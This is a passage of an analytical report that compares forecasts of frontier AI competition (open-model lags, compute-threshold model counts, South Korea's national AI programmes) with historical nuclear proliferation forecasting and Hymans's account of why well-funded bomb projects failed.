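One reason is the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous, because a model can pass it and still probably be the weaker of the two. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Open models were also 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Six or seven months is a better summary of these data than the headline figure of four.

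The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro implied that the model was about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI estimated eight months, using tests it had fixed in advance, including some that are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics test, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 on an unpublished programming test, compared with 78.

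The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lags. According to yaroslavvb, the lag of the best open models on this index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind. According to scaling01, tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and the index does not adjust for how hard each test is. It may be a good guide to everyday usefulness but is a poor guide to general ability. The choice of index can reverse a forecast. When scaling01 extended current trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

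News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent. The 2.7 per cent lead in Stanford's AI Index is a similar figure. These percentages are hard to convert into months, because when two models both approach the maximum score on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the weaker model is as many months behind as before. The 97 and 100 per cent scores on the mathematics test are an example.

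Open models' lag behind closed ones also differs by skill, and it has been tested in unusual detail for cyber ability. UK AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but got only as far as a model almost seven months older in a simulated attack on a company network. Both results improved on 2025, when open models were six to ten months behind. However, UK AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

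Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The gap can look very different on a single test. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Two months later, Epoch AI combined several cyber tests and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

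All of these lags exclude unreleased models, so they are best read as minimums. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI says that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but the public figures would be too high only if those companies held models back for longer than American ones do. In scaling01's view, American laboratories are more likely to hold models back for longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true lag. UK AISI probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them, a smaller bias that makes the lag look longer.

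### The predictions and their outcomes

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that people working on open models were catching up quickly and that neither company had a lasting advantage over them. The memo was right that the lead would be short, since open models were only three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025. But it overestimated how many developers would be at the frontier, because closed American models still lead every broad index three years later.

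A month after the memo appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite view in New Delhi. Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked him whether an Indian startup could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was Anandan's job to try anyway, DailyAI reported. In February 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*, Altman said that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context, but he still thought that staying at the frontier was expensive.

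Altman's remark has held up if it was about small teams with little money, since no such team has reached the frontier. Many people took it as a claim about anyone outside the leading American laboratories. On that reading, he underestimated how many competitors there would be, since several Chinese companies have come within months of OpenAI.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China. He was estimating the current gap rather than making a prediction, but his estimate implied that Chinese developers would not match that spring's American models until 2026 or 2027. They took much less time. The longest lag between American and Chinese models in Epoch AI's series is fourteen months, and it ended in May 2024.

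In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fade as the leading laboratories kept their best methods secret, and that this would give the United States a durable advantage. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks this prediction as wrong because DeepSeek and Alibaba had models three to six months behind the frontier. One reader objected that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not put so much money into the leading companies if they had no lasting advantage. The author replied that open models had clearly not faded, but conceded that it was arguable whether a lead of a few months is a durable advantage. The author would reconsider the verdict if open models lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations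 in a row.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, made the more precise prediction that a leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the race had been closer, with a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies, but did not say which company was ahead, as a reader pointed out. Epoch AI's index, a partial check, shows Google and OpenAI almost level at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, only matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August. That is a lag of three and a half months, just inside the predicted range, although the margin of error allows for a much shorter one. The scenario was not far off, but it probably had too few companies close to the leader.

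The remaining predictions are too recent to judge. Two came in 2026 from Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes. In April, its forecasters expected an open model as capable as Mythos Preview around 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. Later, Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. The trend that scaling01 fitted to the best Chinese models reaches 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027.

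| Made in | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google memo: no company has a lasting lead over open models | Closed US models still lead, by months | Too many |
| June 2023 | Altman: hopeless to compete with OpenAI | No small team at the frontier; Chinese firms within months | Too few, if it covered more than small teams |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: China two or three years behind | Never more than 14 months behind since 2023 | Too late |
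| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: open models fade, durable US lead | Open models still months behind | Too few |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months, or up to about 3.5 on the ECI | Probably too few |
| April 2026 | Sentinel: open model at Mythos level around 15 December 2026 | Range runs to May 2028 | Unresolved |
| July 2026 | SemiAnalysis: Meta overtakes Google within six months | Due January 2027 | Unresolved |
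| July 2026 | scaling01: Chinese model at Mythos level around March 2027 | 90 per cent range runs from late December 2026 to June 2027 | Unresolved |
| 2026 | Sentinel: 73 per cent chance of a Chinese model at 160 on the ECI by March 2027 | Due March 2027 | Unresolved |

### What so few results can show

Only five of these predictions have an outcome. Four of them underestimated how many competitors would come close to the leader or how soon, whereas Cold War experts predicted too many nuclear states. Five outcomes are far too little evidence to conclude that AI forecasters are biased towards expecting too few competitors. If each prediction were equally likely to err in either direction, at least four of the five would err in the same direction three times in eight. The predictions are also not independent, because the progress of Chinese companies since 2024 largely determined how those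 by Altman, Schmidt and Aschenbrenner turned out.

Several verdicts also depend on the definition of the frontier. If only the best models count, all the companies at the frontier have been American, as Altman and Aschenbrenner would have expected. If models six months behind also count, both expected too few competitors. The forecasters rarely said which definition they meant. Forecasts of how many models will pass a given level of training compute avoid this problem, but they count models rather than developers, and the main ones run to 2028.

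The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, though on a wider range of subjects. It publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded by 2026, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong (State of AI Report, 2026). It did better on products and company behaviour than on geopolitics, where it has graded only four predictions and got one fully right. Most of its misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than a billion dollars on training a single model within a year, which was too early. It also reports picking the right trend but the wrong company. Both problems matter for frontier forecasts. For example, a forecaster might correctly expect more Chinese competitors without naming Meituan.

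None of the five resolved predictions came with a probability, so unlike Miller's data on the intelligence analysts of 1957–58, they cannot show whether AI forecasters are overconfident. Sentinel's 73 per cent forecast will be the first on the list with a clear Brier score. It will score about 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 by the deadline and about 0.53 if none does.

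## Does technical capacity predict who builds?

Many of the forecasters who overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons began by asking which countries could. The most systematic attempt to answer that question came in 1960 from the National Planning Association, an American research organisation. As Yusuf recounts, its researchers Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser compared countries on several indices of technological and industrial capability, then sorted 26 of them into three tiers.

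| Tier | Reason for the ranking | Countries | Later built weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years | Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | China, France, India |
| Second | Money and political will, but too few technical staff | Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Netherlands, Poland, Yugoslavia | None |
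| Third | Technical capacity, but too little money | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Spain | South Africa |

Only three of the twelve first-tier countries built nuclear weapons, and one of them, France, hardly counts as a prediction because it tested its first device in February 1960. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built weapons later but appeared in none of the tiers.

The ranking had some predictive value. A quarter of the countries in the first tier built weapons, compared with one in fourteen of those below it. The researchers may also have been right that Belgium or Switzerland could have made a few bombs by 1965, but they were wrong to treat that ability as a guide to what would happen.

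The three omissions have a different cause. Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so both had decades to acquire the plants and expertise they lacked in 1960. Foreign help made this easier, and Yusuf concludes that outside assistance was a major factor in proliferation over the long term. A state that badly wanted a bomb could develop the capacity to build one, so capacity was partly a result of the decision to seek a bomb and not only a condition for it.

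Such lists rest on the assumption, found in Denis Healey's pamphlet of March 1960, that every country able to build a bomb had done so. But the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox thought that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not built one.

### A separate column for inclination

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), Beaton and Maddox listed each country's capability and inclination separately. The table below shows their assessments, which Yusuf reproduces, alongside the outcome for each country.

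| Country | Could build a bomb from | Mood in 1962 | General position | Built weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1957 | Non-nuclear | Hostile to a national force | No |
| India | 1963–65 | Non-nuclear | Creating an option, but sentiment hostile | Yes |
| China | 1963–65 | Nuclear | Unclear | Yes |
| West Germany | 1965 | Nuclear | Seeking an allied arrangement | No |
| Italy | 1966 | Non-nuclear | Allied arrangements only | No |
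| Japan | 1966 | Non-nuclear | Hostile to nuclear weapons | No |
| Sweden | 1969 | Non-nuclear | Hostile to a national force, but in dispute | No |
| Israel | 1968–71 | Non-nuclear | Creating an option | Yes |
| Switzerland | 1970 | Non-nuclear | Hostile to a national force, but in dispute | No |
| Australia | 1971 | Non-nuclear | Uncertain | No |

The columns on inclination are a good guide to which of the ten countries built nuclear weapons. India and Israel were creating an option to build them, the mood in China favored them, and only these three countries went on to build them. The mood in West Germany also favored nuclear weapons, but the country wanted a share in its allies' weapons rather than its own. The capability dates are much less useful, since Canada had the earliest date and never built a bomb.

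Ten countries are a small sample, and it is easier to see which entries mattered once the outcome is known. Beaton and Maddox cited India and Israel, along with Sweden and Canada, as capable states that had chosen not to build, and they expected this to continue. Beaton then went to the other extreme in his 1966 forecast. Five of its eight countries were Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Italy, none of which he and Maddox had described in 1962 as wanting a national force.

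US intelligence separated capacity from inclination even earlier. In a 1957 estimate, it judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce weapons within a decade from their own resources, and that Canada was the least inclined to do so. But assessing inclination separately helps only if the forecaster knows enough to judge it, and fewer than half of the agencies' "yes" judgments about intentions from 1957–58 were right in Miller's scoring.

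Capable states had several reasons not to build nuclear weapons. One was American protection, which left them with less to gain from a bomb of their own. Yusuf attributes the lack of interest among NATO members such as Italy, Norway and Belgium to their trust in American security guarantees. In the 1950s and 1960s, most analysts thought Washington could delay or even prevent European bombs by extending its own weapons to Europe.

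Guarantees do not explain every case. Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite American protection. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral but abstained, and Beaton and Maddox recorded a domestic dispute in each country in which opponents of a national force had the upper hand. West German leaders also had to consider how the Soviet Union would react. No index of industrial capability includes political reasons like these.

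### Forecasting models from computing power

Training compute is the nearest AI equivalent of the 1960 indices. Kumar and Manning used it to forecast how many models developers will release, without asking which firms or governments want to build them.

The forecast started with all the compute the world will devote to AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3 times a year by which training compute had grown in the forecast's data and the 3.4 that an outside analysis projected for all AI compute, with the lower number given three times the weight. The forecast assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for experiments and for running models. It then randomly sampled the share of all training compute that went to the year's largest model, mostly between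 5 and 50 per cent.

The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in each tenfold size range together used about ten times as much compute as models in the range below. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore used about 90 per cent of the total.

With this method, the median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26 (90 per cent interval 45 to 148). But the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year.

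A short calculation shows why one number grows and the other does not. Suppose that developers spend *C* on training in a year and that the largest model uses *M*, which is a share *s* = *M*/*C*. In the pattern just described, models of size *m* or smaller use a fraction *m*/*M* of the total. A narrow range of sizes from *m* to *m* + d*m* then uses *C* d*m*/*M*. Each model in that range costs *m*, so the range contains *C* d*m*/(*Mm*) models. Adding up all the sizes from some lower limit *a* to *M* gives the number of models:

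*N* = ln(*M*/*a*) / *s*.

For models within a factor of ten of the largest, *a* is *M*/10, so *N* = ln(10)/*s*, or about 2.3/*s*. *N* therefore doesn't depend on the total amount of compute. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for *s* is about 0.16, which gives between 14 and 15 models a year, very close to their result.

The number of new models above a fixed threshold *T* each year is ln(*M*/*T*)/*s*, which rises as *M*, the size of the largest model, grows. If *M* grows about fourfold a year, each year brings roughly nine more qualifying models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

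The steady number of models near the frontier is therefore an assumption about concentration rather than a finding. The formula would give about five models a year if the largest model took half of all training compute, and 46 if it took a twentieth. Kumar and Manning treat this share as a measure of how many developers can compete, since a share of one half leaves room for two at the largest scale and one twentieth leaves room for twenty. They expected more developers to join and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of the three, only xAI (now SpaceXAI) is at or near the frontier in late 2026.

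A second forecast gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest training run. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It projects 11 models near the largest run in compute in 2030, with a range from 3 in its conservative scenario to 56 in its aggressive one.

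### The count so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have reached that level. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 by the end of the year, with an interval of 32 to 64, so the count was already in their range with about six months left. Two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4 brought the total to at least three. This is the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025, though several models on the list have no estimate.

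The forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). These numbers are harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing details such as model size and training time, as Stanford HAI notes. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them.

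They may also be using their compute differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. A forecaster who ranked the two models by pretraining compute would have placed GPT-5 below its predecessor, even though GPT-5 is the better model.

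The number of models is also a poor guide to the number of developers. Twelve developers in four countries made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Seven American companies made 26 of them, three Chinese companies made four, the French company Mistral made two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one.

A relative threshold gives a much shorter list. Only six of the models have compute estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3, then the largest, and they came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI or Google made all eight models without an estimate, so those models cannot add another developer. The same five companies are at or near the frontier in late 2026. Relative compute was a good predictor of which companies would lead, but it did not predict that several Chinese developers would follow within months.

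### Chips predict better than money

Before compiling its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI named seven developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Six of the seven had a model above that threshold, a far better rate than the National Planning Association's three in twelve. The comparison favors the list of seven because Epoch AI drew it up as a search aid when many of the models already existed. The list also missed half of the twelve developers with such a model, including Anthropic.

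Microsoft, the exception among the seven, shows that a company can own many chips without using them to train a leading model. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but only Google and Meta are at or near the frontier. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at that time, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the world's capacity therefore belonged to companies that used it for other purposes, as Canada and Sweden did with their nuclear industries.

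Private investment has been a poor predictor of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. According to The Next Web (2026), private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Chinese models were months behind, though a forecast based on that ratio would have put them years behind, as Schmidt did.

This is partly because the investment figures are incomplete. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* cautions that Chinese state guidance funds, through which the government invests in companies, complicate the comparison. AI investment also pays for much besides training, and a follower can reach the leader's level from last year with less compute than the leader needed. Chip numbers are closer to what a training run uses, which is probably why they predict better.

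### What governments are buying

South Korea shows how far a determined government outside the United States and China has come. In August 2025 it launched a competition to develop a national model, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff (The Korea Times, 2025). Five consortia entered, and the government planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained in 2027. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) describes the aim as homegrown models that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones.

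The competition's best model so far is Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies. According to the science ministry, it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The index tends to overrate followers, but tenth place is still an achievement for so little money. The ministry nevertheless dropped Motif from the competition that month because the other three teams did better on usability and practical application.

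The teams had few chips. The government raised its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, when a frontier cluster had around 100,000. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, compared frontier models to nuclear weapons because governments increasingly want to control them. He said Korea would need to invest much more to match Anthropic's Mythos, The Korea Times reported.

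The government has since planned a second, much larger project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that the government would spend 3.9 trillion won on chips and 800 billion won on training data, and that participating companies would have to match its investment.

| | National model competition | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | March 2027 (planned) |
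| Stated aim | Rival leading US and Chinese models | Compete with leading Chinese open models |
| Government money | About 200 billion won ($136 million) | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) |
| Chips | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 in late 2026 | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin |

South Korea plans to spend nearly as much on this one project in one year as European governments together awarded in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, which was about $3.7 billion according to Stanford HAI. The sum is still small compared with what the leading companies spend. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of about $35 billion, ten times the Korean government's contribution.

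France has spent far less public money, with $320 million in AI contracts over those twelve years, and its leading developer, Mistral, is a private company. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is above the European Union's threshold but less than a twentieth of Grok-3's compute.

None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, India or Japan. Epoch AI searched public leaderboards as well as known developers, so it probably did not miss a much larger model from these countries, although some of the 22 borderline cases might belong on the list. The national models that CNAS counted a year later were still far behind.

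Counts of notable models can overstate how close such countries are to the frontier. South Korea came third in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, with five models to France's one. LG AI Research released four notable models that year, as many as DeepSeek. But a model can qualify as notable for reasons other than being near the frontier, such as heavy use or many citations.

### Can a middle power reach the frontier?

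Korean officials think their country can build frontier AI. In August the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap with the world's best models had narrowed and Korea was strengthening its position as one of the three leading AI powers. Bae Kyung-hoon was more cautious. The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed* quotes him as saying the government's entire AI budget was about what a single large American technology company invests. He still believed Korea could challenge frontier models if it invested more aggressively in chips and infrastructure.

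In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) is less confident that building a model is the right goal. Winter-Levy notes that much of the field's funding, chips and best talent is concentrated in the United States and China, and argues that the best strategy for other countries depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

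According to the article, if progress is fast and the premium is large, leading companies will probably find ways to protect their methods, and the US government will probably restrict access to the best models. A middle power might then do better to control something the leaders need. South Korea already has a strong position of this kind because Samsung and SK hynix are two of the world's dominant memory chip makers. Other proposals include pooling countries' resources to build frontier models and concentrating on adopting AI quickly.

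Some of this disagreement is about what "reaching the frontier" means. Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that a determined state can always build last year's model could be true even if no middle power ever trains one of the world's best. The remaining disagreement is over whether the gap will stay small enough for a follower to keep up at a reasonable price. The evidence so far supports Korea's optimists on models some months behind the leaders, since Motif 3 came from a programme with a tiny budget. There is little evidence that a state programme can match the leaders, since none has done so.

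The frontier premium also affects whether a government should want its own model. When the premium is small, a country can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good for a small fraction of the cost, so the main benefit of training its own is independence. A large premium would make a national frontier model much more valuable but also much harder to build. Independence still has some value, as foreign governments saw when Anthropic's best models were withdrawn in June 2026.

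### Wanting a model and paying for it

Nuclear forecasters could have avoided many false positives by asking which capable states wanted a bomb, because few did. The same question would rule out far fewer countries in AI. National model projects are multiplying, and governments announce their ambitions openly. Applied to AI today, Beaton and Maddox's column on mood would have a "yes" for many countries.

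Announcing a frontier AI programme costs almost nothing, but staying near the frontier means paying for every new generation of models, and the willingness to keep paying may be scarce. A forecaster who has learned to consider motivation as well as capacity could therefore repeat the nuclear error in a different form, by concluding that any rich country that says it wants frontier AI will get it.

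If the cost of the final training run keeps growing 3.5 times a year, a state that wants to hold its position relative to the leaders must spend about 12 times as much after two years and 43 times as much after three. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030. To stay within a factor of ten of that, a country would need a cluster worth about $20 billion. That is more than the 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) that South Korea plans to spend on AI, chips and data centres in 2027. Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, describes this budget as separate from the money for the country's own model.

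Slower growth in frontier spending would change the result. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and South Korea has set aside about a tenth of that for chips in 2027. The $30 billion figure already looks too low, because the New Carlisle data centre costs $35 billion, though that cost covers more than chips and the site may not be used for just one training run.

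A government can also choose to let its models fall further behind the best. The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so a steady budget can still produce better models every year. This is a reasonable choice for a country that mainly wants a reliable system in its own language and under its own control. A national programme can therefore run for years without the country ever becoming a frontier developer.

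South Korea's plans are mixed evidence of whether it means to stay near the frontier. The government's financial commitment has grown more than twentyfold since the first competition, which suggests it is serious. But the new project aims to compete with Chinese open models, while the first was meant to rival American ones as well. The older competition will continue with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it is unclear how the government will divide the work between the two. The budgets for 2028 and 2029 will be better evidence of South Korea's intentions than the size of its first large payment.

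## Why do well-funded programmes fail?

A large budget shows that a government wants something, but some governments have spent heavily on nuclear weapons and never built one. Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its project in the 1980s and produced no weapons-grade uranium. Yet George Tenet, a former CIA director, wrote in 2007 that a hundred million dollars would be enough to make a buyer a nuclear power. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, cites this remark as an example of a common belief that getting the bomb depends mainly on money, and argues that the record contradicts it.

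### Later projects did worse

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, counted only "dedicated" projects, in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb, and left out governments that merely explored the idea. Scholars roughly agree on seventeen such projects. The table gives his figures, and the country names come from a discussion of his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*.

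| | Begun before 1970 | Begun since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Successes by 2013 | 7 | 3 |
| Average time to a bomb | about 7 years | about 17 years |
| Succeeded | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Failed | None | Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Yugoslavia |
| Undecided in 2013 | None | Iran |

Iran still has no bomb, so the number of successes has not changed.

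Later nuclear weapons projects were not faster than earlier ones, even though most of the science was public by then and much of the equipment was for sale on the black market. This suggests that technology was not the main obstacle. A lack of money does not explain the failures either. Countries that failed had an average income of $5,520 per person when their projects began, in 1990 international dollars, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded.

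Seventeen cases are few, but the difference between the two periods is unlikely to be luck. Suppose that ten successes fell at random among the seventeen projects. The probability that all seven early projects would be among them is

C(10, 7) / C(17, 7) = 120 / 19,448 ≈ 0.006,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s lost little accuracy by ignoring how programmes were organised, since every dedicated project of their time succeeded. Their false alarms about Sweden and Italy came from misjudging what governments wanted. Forecasts about Iran show the error of ignoring organisation more clearly. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

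### Scientists and their managers

Hymans blames most of the slowdown on bad management. A nuclear project needs many scientists and engineers to cooperate and solve unfamiliar problems, and a leader cannot get this by giving orders. In his account, good managers provide ample resources, let the technical staff control their own work, and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Bad managers rely on greed and fear, set impossible deadlines, and overrule technical decisions, so their staff learn to hide problems and blame one another.

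Hymans argues that the deeper cause is the kind of state that runs the project, and he distinguishes two kinds using terms from the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, strong rules and professional norms deter politicians from interfering in technical matters. A "neopatrimonial" state has a strongman and weak institutions, so nothing stops the leader from interfering. A strongman who badly wants a bomb may therefore do more damage to the project than one who hardly cares. Real states fall between these extremes, but most of the early projects took place in developed countries with fairly strong institutions, and most of the later ones in developing countries without them.

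Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a half-built Iraqi reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing the country's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and putting him in charge of a weapons project. Jafar had been detained for objecting to a colleague's jailing. Hymans thinks that the attack stirred the scientists' national pride and that the work went well at first.

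Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, writes that Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the project in May 1987 and abruptly switched from enriching uranium with magnets to using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also set scientists against each other and made them repeat work colleagues had already finished.

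China was much poorer and in political turmoil, but it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put technical skill ahead of political loyalty, and protected his staff from Mao Zedong. Nie used to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many leading scientists and engineers to work on farms and held back China's nuclear submarine project. The original target date for the bomb test, 1967, fell in the middle of this upheaval.

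### Did interference ruin the Iraqi project?

Other scholars doubt that Saddam or Kamel was mainly responsible for the failure. Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in the discussion edited by McAllister and colleagues, points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blames Jafar, who compartmentalised information and insisted on his own version of magnetic enrichment when a proven one existed. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and heavy industry. Kampani questions whether a strongman's rule was the problem, since the same government succeeded in making missiles and chemical weapons.

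Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, agrees that the scientists usually worked without interference. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), she argues that both dictators had weakened their states to protect their power, and so had no institutions that could plan a complicated project or check its progress. In 1985 Iraq's scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed the delays on another agency, which Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by giving Kamel the nuclear project as well.

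Braut-Hegghammer's view of Kamel's tenure is also very different from Hymans's. In her account, the project began to make progress after Kamel reorganised it, partly because he ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks the staff were too exhausted and divided by 1991 to build a weapon.

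Nobody can settle what would have happened without the war, but the years before 1987 are better evidence, and they favour Braut-Hegghammer and Kampani. Hymans replies that Saddam always ruled his scientists through fear, even if control became extreme only under Kamel. Jafar's arrest supports Hymans's point about fear, but fear does not explain why nobody in the government noticed for six years that the project was in trouble.

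Scientific autonomy can also go wrong when no one checks the scientists. In 1948 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of a secret laboratory on an island. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Hymans describes him as partly a fraud. The American wartime project had much more outside review. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the science administrator Vannevar Bush had three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences study whether a bomb was feasible, and went to President Roosevelt only after the third concluded that it was.

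### Skill that documents do not carry

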